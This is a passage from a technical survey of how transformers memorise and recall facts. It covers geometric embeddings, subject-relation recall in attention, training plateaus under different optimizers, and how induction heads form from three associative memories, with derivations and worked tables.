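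For example, suppose the data link a with b and b with c, in both directions, and d, e and f form a separate chain of the same kind. A lookup table gives the pair a and c a score of 0. Suppose we then drop W, use one vector per item as both key and answer, and fit the inner products to the table under squared loss. These inner products can reproduce only the table's positive eigenvalues, which leaves one direction per chain. The best fit gives a and b a score of 0.5, a and c a score of 0.35, and a and d a score of 0. The vectors therefore encode a relation between a and c, although no example paired them.

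Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for this effect in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. They trained a transformer to memorize every link and to predict the first node of a path from the last, using 75 per cent of the paths for the second task. On the remaining paths, it predicted the first node with up to 100 per cent accuracy, even when paths were up to ten links long. If the model stored the links in a lookup table, it would have to chain all the lookups in a single pass with no training signal for the intermediate steps. They argue that the difficulty of learning this should grow exponentially with path length. This argument is an intuition, not a proof, but models with frozen embeddings did fail at the task. In the trained model, the vectors for the first and last nodes of a path had moved close together. This also happened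 when the model was trained only on individual links.

The obvious explanations don't account for this:

- Capacity did not force it. With frozen embeddings, the same architectures stored small graphs as a table.
- Speed did not favour it. On a small graph, the table formed in two steps of gradient descent, and the geometry took about 100.
- Simplicity did not decide it. For sparse graphs like these, the table is at most about twice as complex as the geometry.

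The nuclear norm is another natural candidate, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues doubt it. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the norm determines how missing entries are filled in, whereas a graph whose links are all in the training data has no missing entries. Noroozizadeh and colleagues concede that cross-entropy leaves the exact scores open, so the norm could still have some influence. In a network with only an embedding layer, training under cross-entropy kept just a few of the graph's strongest directions, even when the vectors had more dimensions than the graph had nodes. The squared-loss staircase would favour those directions only temporarily, so why they persist is an open question.

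The challenge is serious for any theory that fixes the embeddings, but it is unclear how far it applies, because the tasks are symbolic and the models are small. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the table view is enough for unrelated facts, and that a real network probably mixes both forms in ways that are hard to separate.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial reply. It considers N subjects with R relations each, such as birthplace and occupation. In its construction, each subject's embedding is a stack of the vectors for its R answers, and a small feed-forward network picks out the vector for the requested relation. An embedding dimension of 6R log N + 1 is enough, and the network's width needs to grow only as R log N.

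Moving facts into the embeddings does not reduce the storage they need, because N embeddings of this length hold about as many numbers as a large lookup matrix would. An embedding table is also a weight matrix. It multiplies a vector with a single 1 at the token's position, so its keys are exactly orthogonal and a write for one subject never disturbs another. On this reading, outer products still describe the writes, but some of the writes go to the embedding table instead of W.

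Ravfogel and colleagues trained such models on random facts and found that the embeddings were approximately sums of answer vectors, as in the construction. They then froze the feed-forward network and gave the subjects suitable embeddings for a new set of facts. The network answered correctly, which it could not have done if it had stored the old facts.

Their theory also shows a limit on what geometry can do in one pass. For chains of k relations, such as someone's wife's mother, a transformer that answers directly needs either a feed-forward network whose width grows with the number of facts or an embedding dimension that grows roughly as R^k. If the model writes out the intermediate answers, an embedding dimension of order R log N + k is enough.

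## Recalling facts from a subject and a relation in one attention layer

To answer a question such as "what is the capital of France?", a model has to combine "France" and "capital", because each word alone is associated with many answers. Nichani and colleagues turned this into a synthetic task in which one attention layer must find the two relevant tokens in a sequence and recall the fact they identify.

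### The task

Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, so S subjects and R relations give SR facts. Every training sequence contains one random subject and one random relation at random positions, random noise tokens everywhere else, and an end marker. The token after the end marker is the answer for that pair. Different subjects may share an answer, as Brazil and Portugal share a language, but different relations never share one.

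### Reading and answering

The layer has two matrices. The attention matrix gives each token z a reading weight g(z), which depends only on z and the end marker. The value matrix gives each answer a a score V(a, z) = u_aᵀ W_V e_z for token z. The total score adds up over the sequence:

```
score(a) = Σ_t g(z_t) V(a, z_t)
```

This is a simplified form called linear attention. Ordinary attention passes the reading weights through a softmax, so that they add up to 1.

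A solution by hand sets g to 1 for subjects and relations and to 0 for noise tokens. The value matrix then links every subject to all of its answers, and every relation to all of its answers. For a sequence with "France" and "capital", the scores are:

| Answer | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Japanese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

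Both matrices are sums of outer products. The attention matrix maps the end marker to the subject and relation tokens, and the value matrix maps each of those tokens to a mixture of answers. The correct answer gets the highest score because it is the only one associated with both the subject and the relation.

This is why the relations must have separate sets of answers. Suppose Ada was born in Paris and died in Rome, and Ben was born in Rome and died in Paris. The margin of Paris over Rome is a subject term plus a relation term. Across the four facts, the margins of the right city over the wrong one sum to zero because every term cancels, so at least one answer is wrong or tied whatever the matrices contain. A feed-forward layer after the attention can avoid this because its non-linear function can respond to the subject and relation together.

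Nichani and colleagues prove that a softmax attention layer with several heads and random embeddings can store all the facts about S subjects and R relations with SR parameters, up to logarithmic factors, provided there are at least as many relations as answers per relation. The facts can also be stored in a feed-forward layer with roughly SR parameters, in which case attention only picks out the subject and relation tokens. In trained models of many shapes, the number of facts recalled with at least 99 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. Models with small attention layers failed even when the feed-forward layer was large, because attention still has to separate the relevant tokens from the noise.

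### Why the relation comes first

For the training dynamics, Nichani and colleagues use linear attention and orthonormal embeddings. Gradient flow then changes the two matrices as follows:

```
dV(a, z)/dt = g(z) Δ(a, z)
dg(z)/dt    = Σ_a V(a, z) Δ(a, z)

Δ(a, z) = average of (number of times z appears) × (1[a is correct] − p(a))
```

Δ is again a residual weighted by frequency, and each token in the sequence acts as a key. Each matrix's gradient is multiplied by the other matrix, as in a factored memory. If both matrices start small, each token's weights grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the length of that token's vector of Δ values over all answers.

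Suppose there are S = 64 subjects and R = 16 relations, and each of the 1,024 pairs is equally common and has a different answer. At the start of training, every answer has probability 1/1,024.

- A relation appears in 1/16 of the sequences and goes with 64 answers, each correct 1/64 of the time. The length of its Δ vector is about 1/16 × 1/√64 = 1/128.
- A subject appears in 1/64 of the sequences and goes with 16 answers, each correct 1/16 of the time. The length is about 1/64 × 1/√16 = 1/256.
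- A noise token is unrelated to the answer, so its Δ values are zero.

Each relation appears four times as often as each subject, but its signal is spread over four times as many answers, which halves the signal's length. The relation weights therefore grow about twice as fast as the subject weights. With S subjects and R relations, the ratio of the growth rates is about √(S/R).

The relation weights stop growing once the model gives each of the relation's 64 answers a probability of 1/64. The prediction for any single sequence is still poor, but the residuals average to zero over all subjects, so Δ is zero for the relation token. Only the subject tokens still have a useful gradient, and their weights are tiny, so the loss stays nearly flat until the subject weights grow.

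### The plateau in numbers

On the plateau, the correct answer has a probability of 1/64, or 1.6 per cent, and the loss is log 64 = 4.16. At the start of training, the probability was 0.1 per cent and the loss was log 1,024 = 6.93. The model now always gives an answer of the right type, but picks at random among the 64 answers of that type, such as the 64 capitals.

If the model had learned the subject first, it would have 16 candidates left instead of 64, and a loss of 2.77. Under gradient flow, the model learns the less informative token first because that token's weights grow faster.

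The full course of training can be calculated from a result in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, where Li and colleagues study the version of the task with a different answer for every pair. The answers form a grid with a row for each subject and a column for each relation, and a score is a row term plus a column term. Softmax turns this sum into a product:

```
p(correct) = 1/(1 + (S − 1) exp(−m_S)) × 1/(1 + (R − 1) exp(−m_R))
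```

Here m_S is the score advantage that the subject token gives to its own answers, and m_R is the same for the relation. The first factor is the probability that the model's answer belongs to the right subject, and the second that it belongs to the right relation. If the two matrices start in balance, the equations of Li and colleagues reduce to

```
dm_S/dt = 2 √(1 − 1/S) m_S / (√R (S − 1 + exp m_S))
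dm_R/dt = 2 √(1 − 1/R) m_R / (√S (R − 1 + exp m_R))
```

Starting both at 10⁻⁶ gives:

| Time | Right relation | Right subject | Correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| 750 | 7% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 6.85 |
| 1,000 | 47% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 4.92 |
| 1,250 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 4.21 |
| 1,500 | 97% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4.07 |
| 1,750 | 98% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.43 |
| 2,000 | 99% | 48% | 47% | 0.75 |
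| 2,500 | 99% | 96% | 95% | 0.05 |

The relation factor reaches one half at time 1,006 and the subject factor at time 2,005. Starting at 10⁻¹² instead would nearly double both times and lengthen the plateau.

Neither equation contains the other's variable, so the subject weights grow at the same speed whether or not the model has already learned the relation. The model finishes learning the relation earlier, but learning the subject does not depend on this.

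The plateau also depends on training both matrices. If every reading weight is fixed at 1 and only the value matrix learns, the gradient on each correct link starts at the same size, 1/(SR), because a subject and a relation occur together equally often whether we count from the subject or the relation. When the relation factor reaches 50 per cent, the subject factor is already at about 26 per cent, and the loss has no plateau.

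### What the theorems cover

Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient flow on their model eventually brings the loss to zero. A second theorem covers the plateau. If the starting weights are small enough, there is a time at which the prediction is as close as desired to the best one based on the relation alone, while all subject and noise weights are still tiny. It requires

```
S ≥ 8 R √(2D)
```

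where D is the largest number of different answers to one relation, and also a large supply of noise tokens. With a different answer for every pair, D equals S, and the condition becomes S ≥ 128 R². For 16 relations that means at least 32,768 subjects, so the theorem does not apply to the example with 64. The analysis by Li and colleagues does, though it assumes a more symmetric starting point.

The plateau occurs even with far fewer subjects than the theorem requires. Nichani and colleagues trained the linear model with S = 16, R = 4 and D = 8, where the condition would require 128 subjects. The loss levelled off at log 8 = 2.08 before falling to zero. A softmax attention head with random, overlapping embeddings also learned the relation before the subject.

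They describe this stage as a form of hallucination, because the model gives a plausible answer that is usually wrong. The comparison is fair for a sampled answer, but the model's probabilities on the plateau are calibrated. It gives every capital 1/64, which is the best possible prediction without using the subject. The plateau is temporary in this task, so it can explain hallucination in a finished model only for facts it has not yet learned. Facts about rare subjects are likely candidates, since Nichani and colleagues show that a subject's reading weight grows at a rate at most proportional to the subject's frequency.

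### How the optimizer changes the order

Li and colleagues define each factor's learning time as the time it takes to reach a target probability 1 − δ. Under gradient flow, the subject's learning time divided by the relation's is about √(S/R), up to logarithmic factors. In their simulation with 64 subjects and 16 relations, the ratio is about 2, as in the table above.

Gradient flow also slows near the end. In the worked example, the subject factor reaches 99 per cent at about time 3,700, but 99.9 per cent only at about 15,000. As with a single matrix, the learning time grows almost in proportion to 1/δ.

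Spectral gradient flow models Muon with exact orthogonalization, no momentum and infinitely small steps. It removes most of the gap in learning speed between the subject and the relation. In the value matrix, orthogonalization gives the subject part and the relation part equal singular values, so both grow at the same speed. In the attention matrix, the gradient is a single outer product, so orthogonalization only rescales it to a fixed length. When one factor is already well learned, its share of the gradient shrinks, and the other factor takes up most of the fixed-length update.

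Early in training, both m_S and m_R then grow as t²/√(2SR), where t is the training time. The subject still takes slightly longer to learn because it has 63 alternatives instead of 15, so reaching a probability of one half requires a score advantage of 4.1 instead of 2.7. This alone would make the ratio of the learning times √(4.1/2.7) ≈ 1.24, but the update also shifts towards the slower factor, which reduces the ratio further. Li and colleagues find a ratio close to 1. The learning times also grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

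In this task, all facts are equally common, as are all subjects and all relations, but each subject appears in fewer examples than each relation. Muon's advantage therefore comes from this difference, whereas for a single memory it came from rare answers.

Under sign descent, the simplified model of Adam, the order depends on the embeddings. Li and colleagues compare coordinate vectors with Hadamard vectors, which are also orthonormal but have entries of equal size in every coordinate. If the answers use coordinate vectors, the ratio is about 1 whatever the subjects and relations use. If the answers use Hadamard vectors, their formulas give the following for S = 64 and R = 16, ignoring constants and logarithms:

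| Subject vectors | Relation vectors | Subject time ÷ relation time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard | Coordinate | √R | 4 |
| Hadamard | Hadamard | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate | Coordinate | √(R/S) | 0.5 |
| Coordinate | Hadamard | 1/√S | 0.125 |

In the last two rows, the model learns the subject first. Gradient flow and spectral flow give the same order for any orthonormal embeddings.

Li and colleagues then trained the attention layer with random batches and momentum, and the learning-time ratios followed the same pattern. In their most realistic test, they trained a 35-million-parameter version of Pythia on questions about 8,192 invented people with six attributes each, such as birthplace and employer. With all three optimizers (SGD, AdamW and Muon), almost all wrong answers were the right type of attribute but belonged to another person. The rate of these errors barely fell before step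 10,000 with SGD. It fell much earlier with Muon, and AdamW was in between. After step 30,000 all three had similar accuracy, so Muon saved training time but did not store more facts. The comparison used only one peak learning rate per optimizer, which could explain part of the gap.

### Finite data and overlapping embeddings

These results assume unlimited data and orthonormal embeddings. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions but simplifies the task. Each sequence consists of L random tokens, one of which carries an extra trigger vector marking it as relevant. The answer depends only on that token, so the model doesn't have to combine a subject with a relation. Each of the N tokens in the vocabulary has its own answer, and the model is trained on n sequences.

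Training consists of three gradient steps:

1. A small step on the value matrix. Attention is still uniform, so this step links the answer to every token in the sequence, and the correct link gets only 1/L of the weight.
2. A large step on the attention matrix. The links from the first step are just strong enough to show that the trigger direction predicts the answer.
3. A large step on the value matrix, which now receives mostly the marked token and can store the associations cleanly.

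The second step is the difficult one. The useful signal for the trigger is proportional to 1/(N L²), so it weakens quickly as sequences get longer. It competes with noise from the limited sample and from overlaps between the token vectors, and with a bias because the average of the token vectors is not exactly zero. Some irrelevant parts of the input remain here, whereas they cancelled in the earlier copying task because the data were unlimited.

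For attention without a feed-forward layer, Vural and colleagues prove that three steps give almost perfect recall if, up to logarithmic factors,

```
d² ≥ N    and    d² ≥ N^(2/3) L^(8/3) / n^(4/3)
```

The first condition is about capacity, and the second is about finding the marked token. If n is about N, the smallest number of sequences that shows the model every token, the second condition adds no further requirement as long as L is below N^(5/8). With 10,000 associations and sequences of up to about 300 tokens, a dimension of about 100 would be enough if we ignore constants and logarithms. If the sequences are as long as the vocabulary is large, d has to be about N, and the advantage of overlapping embeddings disappears. Increasing n to N^1.5 lowers the required d² in this case from N² to N^(4/3).

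A feed-forward layer of width m allows a smaller d, but its first matrix stays fixed at random values in this analysis and adds noise of its own. In the range that the experiments cover, the conditions are

```
m d ≥ N    and    n d √m ≥ N L²
```

With L = √N and n about N, a layer of width d² needs an embedding dimension of about N^0.5 and N^1.5 parameters in total. Increasing the width to d³ reduces the required dimension to N^0.4 but raises the parameter count to N^1.6. Raising n to N^1.5 reduces the parameter count for width d² to about N, the minimum that capacity allows.

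The experiments support these exponents. For attention alone with L about N, the fitted exponent of d² was 2.02 with the smaller sample (predicted 2) and 1.42 with the larger one (predicted 1.3). But Vural and colleagues fitted these lines at accuracies of 10 to 15 per cent, whereas the theorem concerns accuracy close to 100 per cent.

They also trained the attention-only model with Adam for 16 passes through the data. The required size was close to the three-step prediction after one pass and fell to nearly the capacity limit with further passes. Smaller batches also reduced it. Long sequences therefore increase the required size most early in training, and the three-step conditions do not limit what the model can store after longer training.

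The paper gives a lower bound meant to show that the trade-off is partly unavoidable. Under this bound, methods that use only noisy statistics of the attention layer's initial output fail if n is below about N × min(1, L/d²). This threshold never exceeds N, and a model needs at least N sequences just to see every token, so the bound is weak evidence that long sequences require extra data.

Vural and colleagues suggest training mostly on short, informative sequences and relying on the learned mechanism to work on long ones. They note that developers already extend language models to long contexts in a similar way, but they did not test the idea.

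### Idealizations that remain

No theorem here covers the subject and relation task with both overlapping embeddings and training to convergence. The proofs of the plateau use linear attention with orthonormal embeddings, and the proofs for overlapping embeddings use three training steps and a single marked token. The evidence that the plateau persists when embeddings overlap comes from the experiments with the softmax head and the Pythia model.

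The proofs by Nichani and Li also merge the query and key matrices into one, and the value and output matrices into another. Huang and colleagues showed that merging the value and output matrices changes which combinations outside the training data a model gets right. Here training covers every pair, so merging is less likely to change the final answers than the timing of learning. Training the four matrices separately would add two more factors to the growth equations, and small starting values would then probably spread the learning times further apart.

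The reading weight of a token depends only on the token and the end marker. If a sequence mentions both France and Japan and the relation is "capital", the hand-built layer gives Paris and Tokyo the same score. In Vural's task, the trigger vector marks the relevant token, but this vector is part of the input, so the model does not have to learn where to put it. In a transformer, an earlier layer would have to add this mark.

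## An induction head built from three associative memories

In the task of Vural and colleagues, the input marks the relevant token, whereas an induction head creates such marks during processing. One attention layer labels every token with the token before it, and the next layer uses these labels to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. If the text contains "a b" and later "a" again, the mechanism predicts "b". Bietti and colleagues build it from three associative memories and show how three gradient steps can create them.

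### The bigram task

Bietti and colleagues generate sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters come from a bigram model, which draws each one according to how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare's text. A few characters are trigger tokens, each followed throughout a sequence by an output token drawn at random for that sequence. For example, "q" may always be followed by "m" in one sequence and by "s" in the next.

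Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, compare this to text on a single theme, where "network" keeps following "neural". They argue that without such repeated pairs, a transformer trained on data from a bigram model would gain nothing by developing an induction head.

Accuracy is measured only on a trigger's second and later occurrences, because nothing in the text indicates its output token at the first. A two-layer transformer reached over 99 per cent when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 per cent when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent. In a single layer, the attention weight that the second "a" gives to "b" depends only on the two characters and their positions, which don't show that "b" came directly after an "a".

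### Attention with one matrix per layer

An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three separate matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the inner product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one. Softmax turns these inner products into weights. The layer averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the vector at the current position.

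The inner product of query and key equals h_sᵀ W h_t, where h_t is the vector at the current position, h_s the vector at the position it reads from, and W a product of the query and key matrices. W is therefore an associative memory that receives the current vector and returns the vector to match. (In this memory the attention query acts as the key, and the attention key as the answer.)

Bietti and colleagues simplify the transformer so that each trained matrix has one job. They freeze the token, position and output embeddings at random values and replace the query matrices by the identity, which leaves one trainable attention matrix per layer. They also freeze the first layer's value and output matrices, whose product is G below, and the second layer's value matrix, H. With r_t as the vector for position t, the induction head consists of

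```
W_prev  = Σ_t r_{t−1} r_tᵀ         position t       → position t−1
W_match = Σ_k (G e_k) e_kᵀ         token k          → label "k came just before"
W_out   = Σ_k u_k (H e_k)ᵀ         relabelled k     → answer k
```

The sum in W_match runs over all tokens that can be triggers. (The paper's main text writes the first two matrices as their transposes, and its appendix uses the form shown here.)

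The frozen matrices G and H are large and random, so multiplying an embedding by either one roughly preserves its length and makes it nearly orthogonal to the original and to all other embeddings. At d = 128, the dimension in most of the experiments, a typical overlap is about 0.09. Without G, the position of "b" in "a b" would hold e_b + e_a, the same sum as the position of "a" in "b a". A query from a later "a" would then match equally well with a position that holds "a" and one that follows it. With G, the position of "b" holds e_b + G e_a, which represents the current token and its predecessor differently.

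### One sequence through both layers

In the sequence "c a b d a", "b" should come next. Multiplying W_prev and W_match by 10 makes the attention weights sharp.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | a | b | d | a |
| Label from layer 1 | c | c | a | b | d |
| Weight in layer 2, read from position 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first layer, W_prev turns r_3 into r_2, so position 3 reads position 2 and receives the label G e_a. Position 1 has no predecessor and can only read itself. In the second layer, W_match turns the e_a at position 5 into G e_a, which matches the label at position 3. The layer passes on H e_b, and W_out turns it into u_b.

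Without the factor of 10, position 3 would get only 27 per cent of the weight in the second layer. The two positions that hold "a" would get 40 per cent between them, so the model would predict "a".

The construction also has a flaw at the start of a sequence. If "a" is the first token, it attends to itself and receives its own label, so the second layer splits its weight between "a" and "b". Wang and Sato's formula for the scores of such a model includes a correction for this case.

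### Global bigrams in the feed-forward matrix

The other trained matrix stores which token usually follows which:

```
W_F = Σ_i Σ_j log π(j | i) u_j e_iᵀ
```

Here π(j | i) is the frequency with which j follows i in ordinary text. W_F adds log π(j | a) to the score of every answer j, and the induction head adds to the score of "b". If "b" normally follows "a" once in 1,000 cases and the most common successor follows it 300 times in 1,000, "b" gets the higher score only if the head adds more than log 300 ≈ 5.7. W_out must therefore be scaled up too.

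If the triggers are the same in every sequence, W_F can leave them out. If they vary, the right choice depends on the sequence. In the models Bietti and colleagues trained, the output usually followed the head, except when the head's answer was also among the likely global successors.

Wang and Sato calculate that, when the attention memories are strong, the score of answer v is approximately log π(v | a) plus a constant times the fraction of earlier occurrences of a that were followed by v. They tested this on a transformer trained on pairs of capitals and countries, using prompts that paired one capital with two different words. The model's preferred answer switched when the two pairings were about equally frequent, as the formula predicts.

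### Step 1: the output memory

Gradient descent may never find suitable matrices even if they exist, as *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) notes about its own construction of an induction head. The third theorem of Bietti and colleagues addresses whether gradient descent finds them in a simplified setting with one trigger, N equally likely tokens, and no feed-forward matrix. The loss counts only the prediction after the trigger's second occurrence, at position T. All three matrices start at zero, and each takes one gradient step on exact averages over the data while the others stay fixed.

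W_out takes its step first. With both attention matrices at zero, each layer averages over all the positions it can see, so W_out receives a blend of the whole sequence. The correct answer is always somewhere in this blend, because it followed the trigger's first occurrence. With N = 65 and T = 256, a token appears about 4.9 times on average in sequences where it is the answer and 3.9 times in sequences generally. As in the copying task, the gradient keeps this difference and everything unrelated to the answer averages out:

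```
score of answer k for relabelled token j  ≈  η/(NT) if k = j, and nearly 0 otherwise
```

The step also stores an unwanted association. The first layer's average contains the output token's label G e_k, so W_out also links that label, relabelled by H, to answer k. With uniform tokens, the trigger's first occurrence is equally likely at any earlier position, and this second link is then almost exactly as strong as the correct one. Bietti and colleagues expect it to matter less once attention becomes focused, and they simplify the next step so that it has no effect.

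As in the model of Im and colleagues, the gradients for the attention matrices pass through the output matrix, so W_out has to learn first. If W_out is random instead of zero, those gradients are mostly noise. But W_out cannot solve the task alone, because a blend doesn't reveal which token followed the trigger. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves a similar limit for another task: if either the attention layer or the output layer is fixed independently of the target, the other cannot make up for it.

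### Step 2: the matching memory

W_out now gives the answer a higher score when the second layer puts more weight on a position that holds the answer. The gradient for W_match therefore stores, under the trigger, the difference between the labels at those positions and the labels at an average position.

The first layer is still untrained, so the label at position t is the average of the labels of all tokens up to t. The trigger's share of this average is zero before the trigger appears and 1/t afterwards, so it shrinks with distance from the trigger. The output token comes directly after the trigger, where the share is still close to its peak. With T = 256, the trigger's average share is 0.020 at the output token's position and 0.004 at a typical position. W_match therefore links the trigger to its own label even though each position still carries a mixture of labels.

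### Step 3: the previous-token memory

The label that W_match selects now affects the prediction, so the gradient for W_prev is no longer zero. Loss falls if the output token's position carries more of the trigger's label, which requires that position to read from the trigger. Triggers and output tokens change from sequence to sequence, but the trigger is always exactly one position earlier. After averaging, only this relation between positions remains:

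```
r_{t−1}ᵀ W_prev r_t  ∝  P(t_q = t−1) / t      (for large t)
```

where t_q is the position of the first trigger. The factor 1/t arises because the untrained first layer spreads its weight over t positions. If t_q is equally likely to be anywhere, the association for position 200 is a twentieth as strong as the one for position 10.

Wang and Sato remove this weakness by replacing the position vectors with vectors for relative distance. W_prev then links every token to "one step back", and all positions contribute to the same association. They trained both versions on sequences of 256 tokens. The version with absolute positions failed to store most of the associations beyond position 128, whereas the relative version stored over 90 per cent. However, the first layer of the relative version only works for tokens that occurred in training.

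### Why predictions stay near chance

The example sequence shows how little the first two steps help. Suppose each attention step is large enough to give its matrix the strength used earlier. The second layer then distributes its weight at position 5 over the tokens as follows:

| Trained so far | a | b (correct) | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_out | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| W_out and W_match | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
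| All three | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second step makes the prediction worse here. The trigger's share of the label is largest at the position of the first "a", so the model predicts the trigger. Bietti and colleagues describe the same outcome in the general case.

A lemma by Wang and Sato states that all tokens still have probability 1/N after the first two steps, but its proof only shows that their scores are equal on average over all sequences. The scores can differ a lot within a single sequence, as they do here. The derivation of step 3 treats the predictions as uniform, so it is most accurate when the earlier steps are small.

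### Does the vocabulary have to be enormous?

The proof of step 2 contains an error term. Apart from the place after the trigger, the answer can also appear elsewhere by chance, next to irrelevant labels. Bietti and colleagues bound the effect of these repeats by a constant times T/N, which is roughly the expected number of repeats. The signal is at least of order 1/T, so the bound guarantees the right association only if

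```
1/T ≫ T/N,   or   N ≫ T²
```

Their experiments use N = 65 and T = 256, so T² is about 1,000 times N. Ignoring constants, the signal is 0.004 and the error bound is 3.9. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000, the condition would require sequences much shorter than 224 tokens. Wang and Sato repeat the derivation with relative positions and keep the same error term.

Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and note that a finer analysis could exploit how little the other tokens depend on the answer. In their idealised setting, a symmetry argument removes the condition altogether. If the embeddings and labels are exactly orthonormal, step 2 stores for trigger q a multiple of

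```
E[ Σ_{t: z_t = y} (l_t − l̄) | q ]
```

where z_t is the token at position t, y is the answer, l_t is the blend of labels at position t and l̄ is its average over positions. The label shares in each l_t add up to 1, and so do those in l̄, so the shares in the difference add up to 0. All tokens are equally likely, so the N − 1 wrong labels are interchangeable and must receive the same amount. If the correct label receives S, each wrong one receives −S/(N − 1).

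W_match is then correct whenever S is positive, however small the vocabulary. For N = 65 and T = 256, S is about 0.016 and each wrong label gets about −0.0002. Chance repeats of the answer lower S by only about 4 per cent, because on average they carry nearly the same labels as any other position. The original bound is so loose because it adds the absolute values of these contributions and ignores cancellation between them.

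Step 3 has a similar gap. Its signal is 1/(T − 1) and its error is of order 1/N, so this estimate would require N to be much larger than T. An exact count shows that at N = 65, position t − 1 beats every other position by at least 98 per cent of the full signal, except at the very end of the sequence.

The condition N ≫ T² is therefore a weakness of the published proof rather than of the mechanism. The theorem as proved doesn't cover the paper's experiments, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to fail there.

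### What the other assumptions leave open

The cancellation needs exact averages. In a sequence of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65, the answer appears about four times by chance and once because of the trigger. In a small batch, the chance appearances leave noise. Bietti and colleagues tested this for W_out with Shakespeare's character frequencies and five random triggers. The one-step estimate recovered useful associations after a few batches of 8,192 tokens, and more easily in higher dimensions. They report no such test for the two attention matrices, which depend on smaller differences.

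The symmetry argument also requires tokens to be equally common. With real character frequencies, the wrong labels are no longer interchangeable, and a very common character could receive a larger share than the others.

The restrictions to one trigger and to the trigger's second occurrence look less serious. The output tokens of other triggers don't depend on the answer, so they mostly add noise. Bietti and colleagues say the loss extends easily to later occurrences. They justify leaving out ordinary tokens by arguing that W_F learns the global bigrams quickly, after which the triggers dominate the loss. They base this argument on their experiments and don't prove it.

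The proof also assumes that each step starts from error-free memories, such as exactly the right associations in W_out and W_match at step 3, so errors from earlier steps cannot build up. It replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation and lets the first layer match positions only. *What One Cannot, Two Can* keeps softmax attention and relative positions, and shows that gradient descent learns an induction head on sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one. But it trains only the main parts of the model and treats the rest as already close to optimal.

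In practice, gradient descent updates all of a transformer's matrices together. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyse this joint training on a related task. The input is a list of n item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model has to return that item's label. Each layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps the parts separate without random relabelling.

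They prove that, starting from zero, only 19 numbers ever change, whatever the size of the model. In their experiments, three of these numbers formed the induction head, one for each of the three memories. Training only those three gave almost the same learning curve, with slightly faster learning.

When only these three numbers are trainable, the output memory always emerges first, then the matching memory, then the previous-token memory, even though all three can change from the start. The output memory takes time proportional to n, because the correct label makes up about 1/n of the untrained average. The matching memory also depends on a second untrained average, so its gradient is of order 1/n² and it takes time proportional to n². Once both have formed, the previous-token memory gets a strong gradient and forms quickly. Doubling the length of the list therefore roughly quadruples the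 time until the whole mechanism works.

This proof assumes a squared loss, gradient flow, orthonormal inputs and a question that is always about the last pair. The model can't find the answer from position alone, because the position vectors are random in every sequence. The proof shows that the order used by Bietti and colleagues can arise without anyone imposing it, at least in a model this small.

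## The order in which trained transformers acquire an induction head

The theory predicts that the output memory W_out forms first, then the matching memory W_match, then the previous-token memory W_prev. But the proofs either fix this order in advance or cover only a model with three trainable parameters. Ordinary training updates every matrix at once, with random batches and overlapping embeddings. Several groups have therefore tracked the memories during real training runs. They mostly used two-layer transformers because a single layer predicts only about 55 per cent of the output tokens correctly.

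### Testing each memory on its own

Bietti and colleagues trained their simplified two-layer transformer on the bigram task with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, drawing 512 new sequences of 256 characters for every step. Accuracy shows only whether the whole mechanism works, so they also tested each matrix separately with a recall probe. The probe lists the associations that the matrix should hold and computes the share it gets right:

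```
recall(W) = share of target pairs (x, y) for which y has the highest score u_zᵀ W e_x
```

For W_match, for example, x is a token and y is the label for "this token came just before". The probe does not measure the size of the margins, so a head can have high recall and still not work. The hand-built matrices have perfect recall at any scale, but in the example sequence "c a b d a" they gave the right prediction only once they were multiplied by 10.

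To find out which memory depends on which, Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. They left out the feed-forward matrix W_F and trained only on the predictions after a trigger's second and later occurrences, with five random triggers per sequence.

| Trained during the first 300 steps | Result |
|---|---|
| W_match and W_prev | Neither matrix learns its associations |
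| W_out | Learns the right associations, but accuracy stays low |
| W_out and W_match | W_match learns its associations |
| W_out and W_prev | W_prev learns less easily than W_match does in the row above |
| All three | The two attention memories seem to help each other |

W_out alone reaches only low accuracy because untrained attention gives the model an unordered mixture of the sequence. The output token is more frequent than usual in this mixture, but other characters can be just as frequent by chance. This weak signal is still enough for W_out to learn which answer belongs to which token.

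The freezing runs are better evidence than a normal run's probe curves that W_out is learned first, because one curve can rise after another without depending on it. The evidence that W_match is learned before W_prev is weaker. Bietti and colleagues say only that their results suggest this order, and training the two together worked better than training them in turn.

W_prev also learned the first 64 positions much faster than the later ones, as the derivation with absolute positions predicts. Bietti and colleagues also attribute this to the data, because the head can work if W_prev finds only the first occurrence of each trigger, which is usually early. A character that makes up 5 per cent of the text appears within the first 64 positions in 96 per cent of sequences, so few examples train the later positions.

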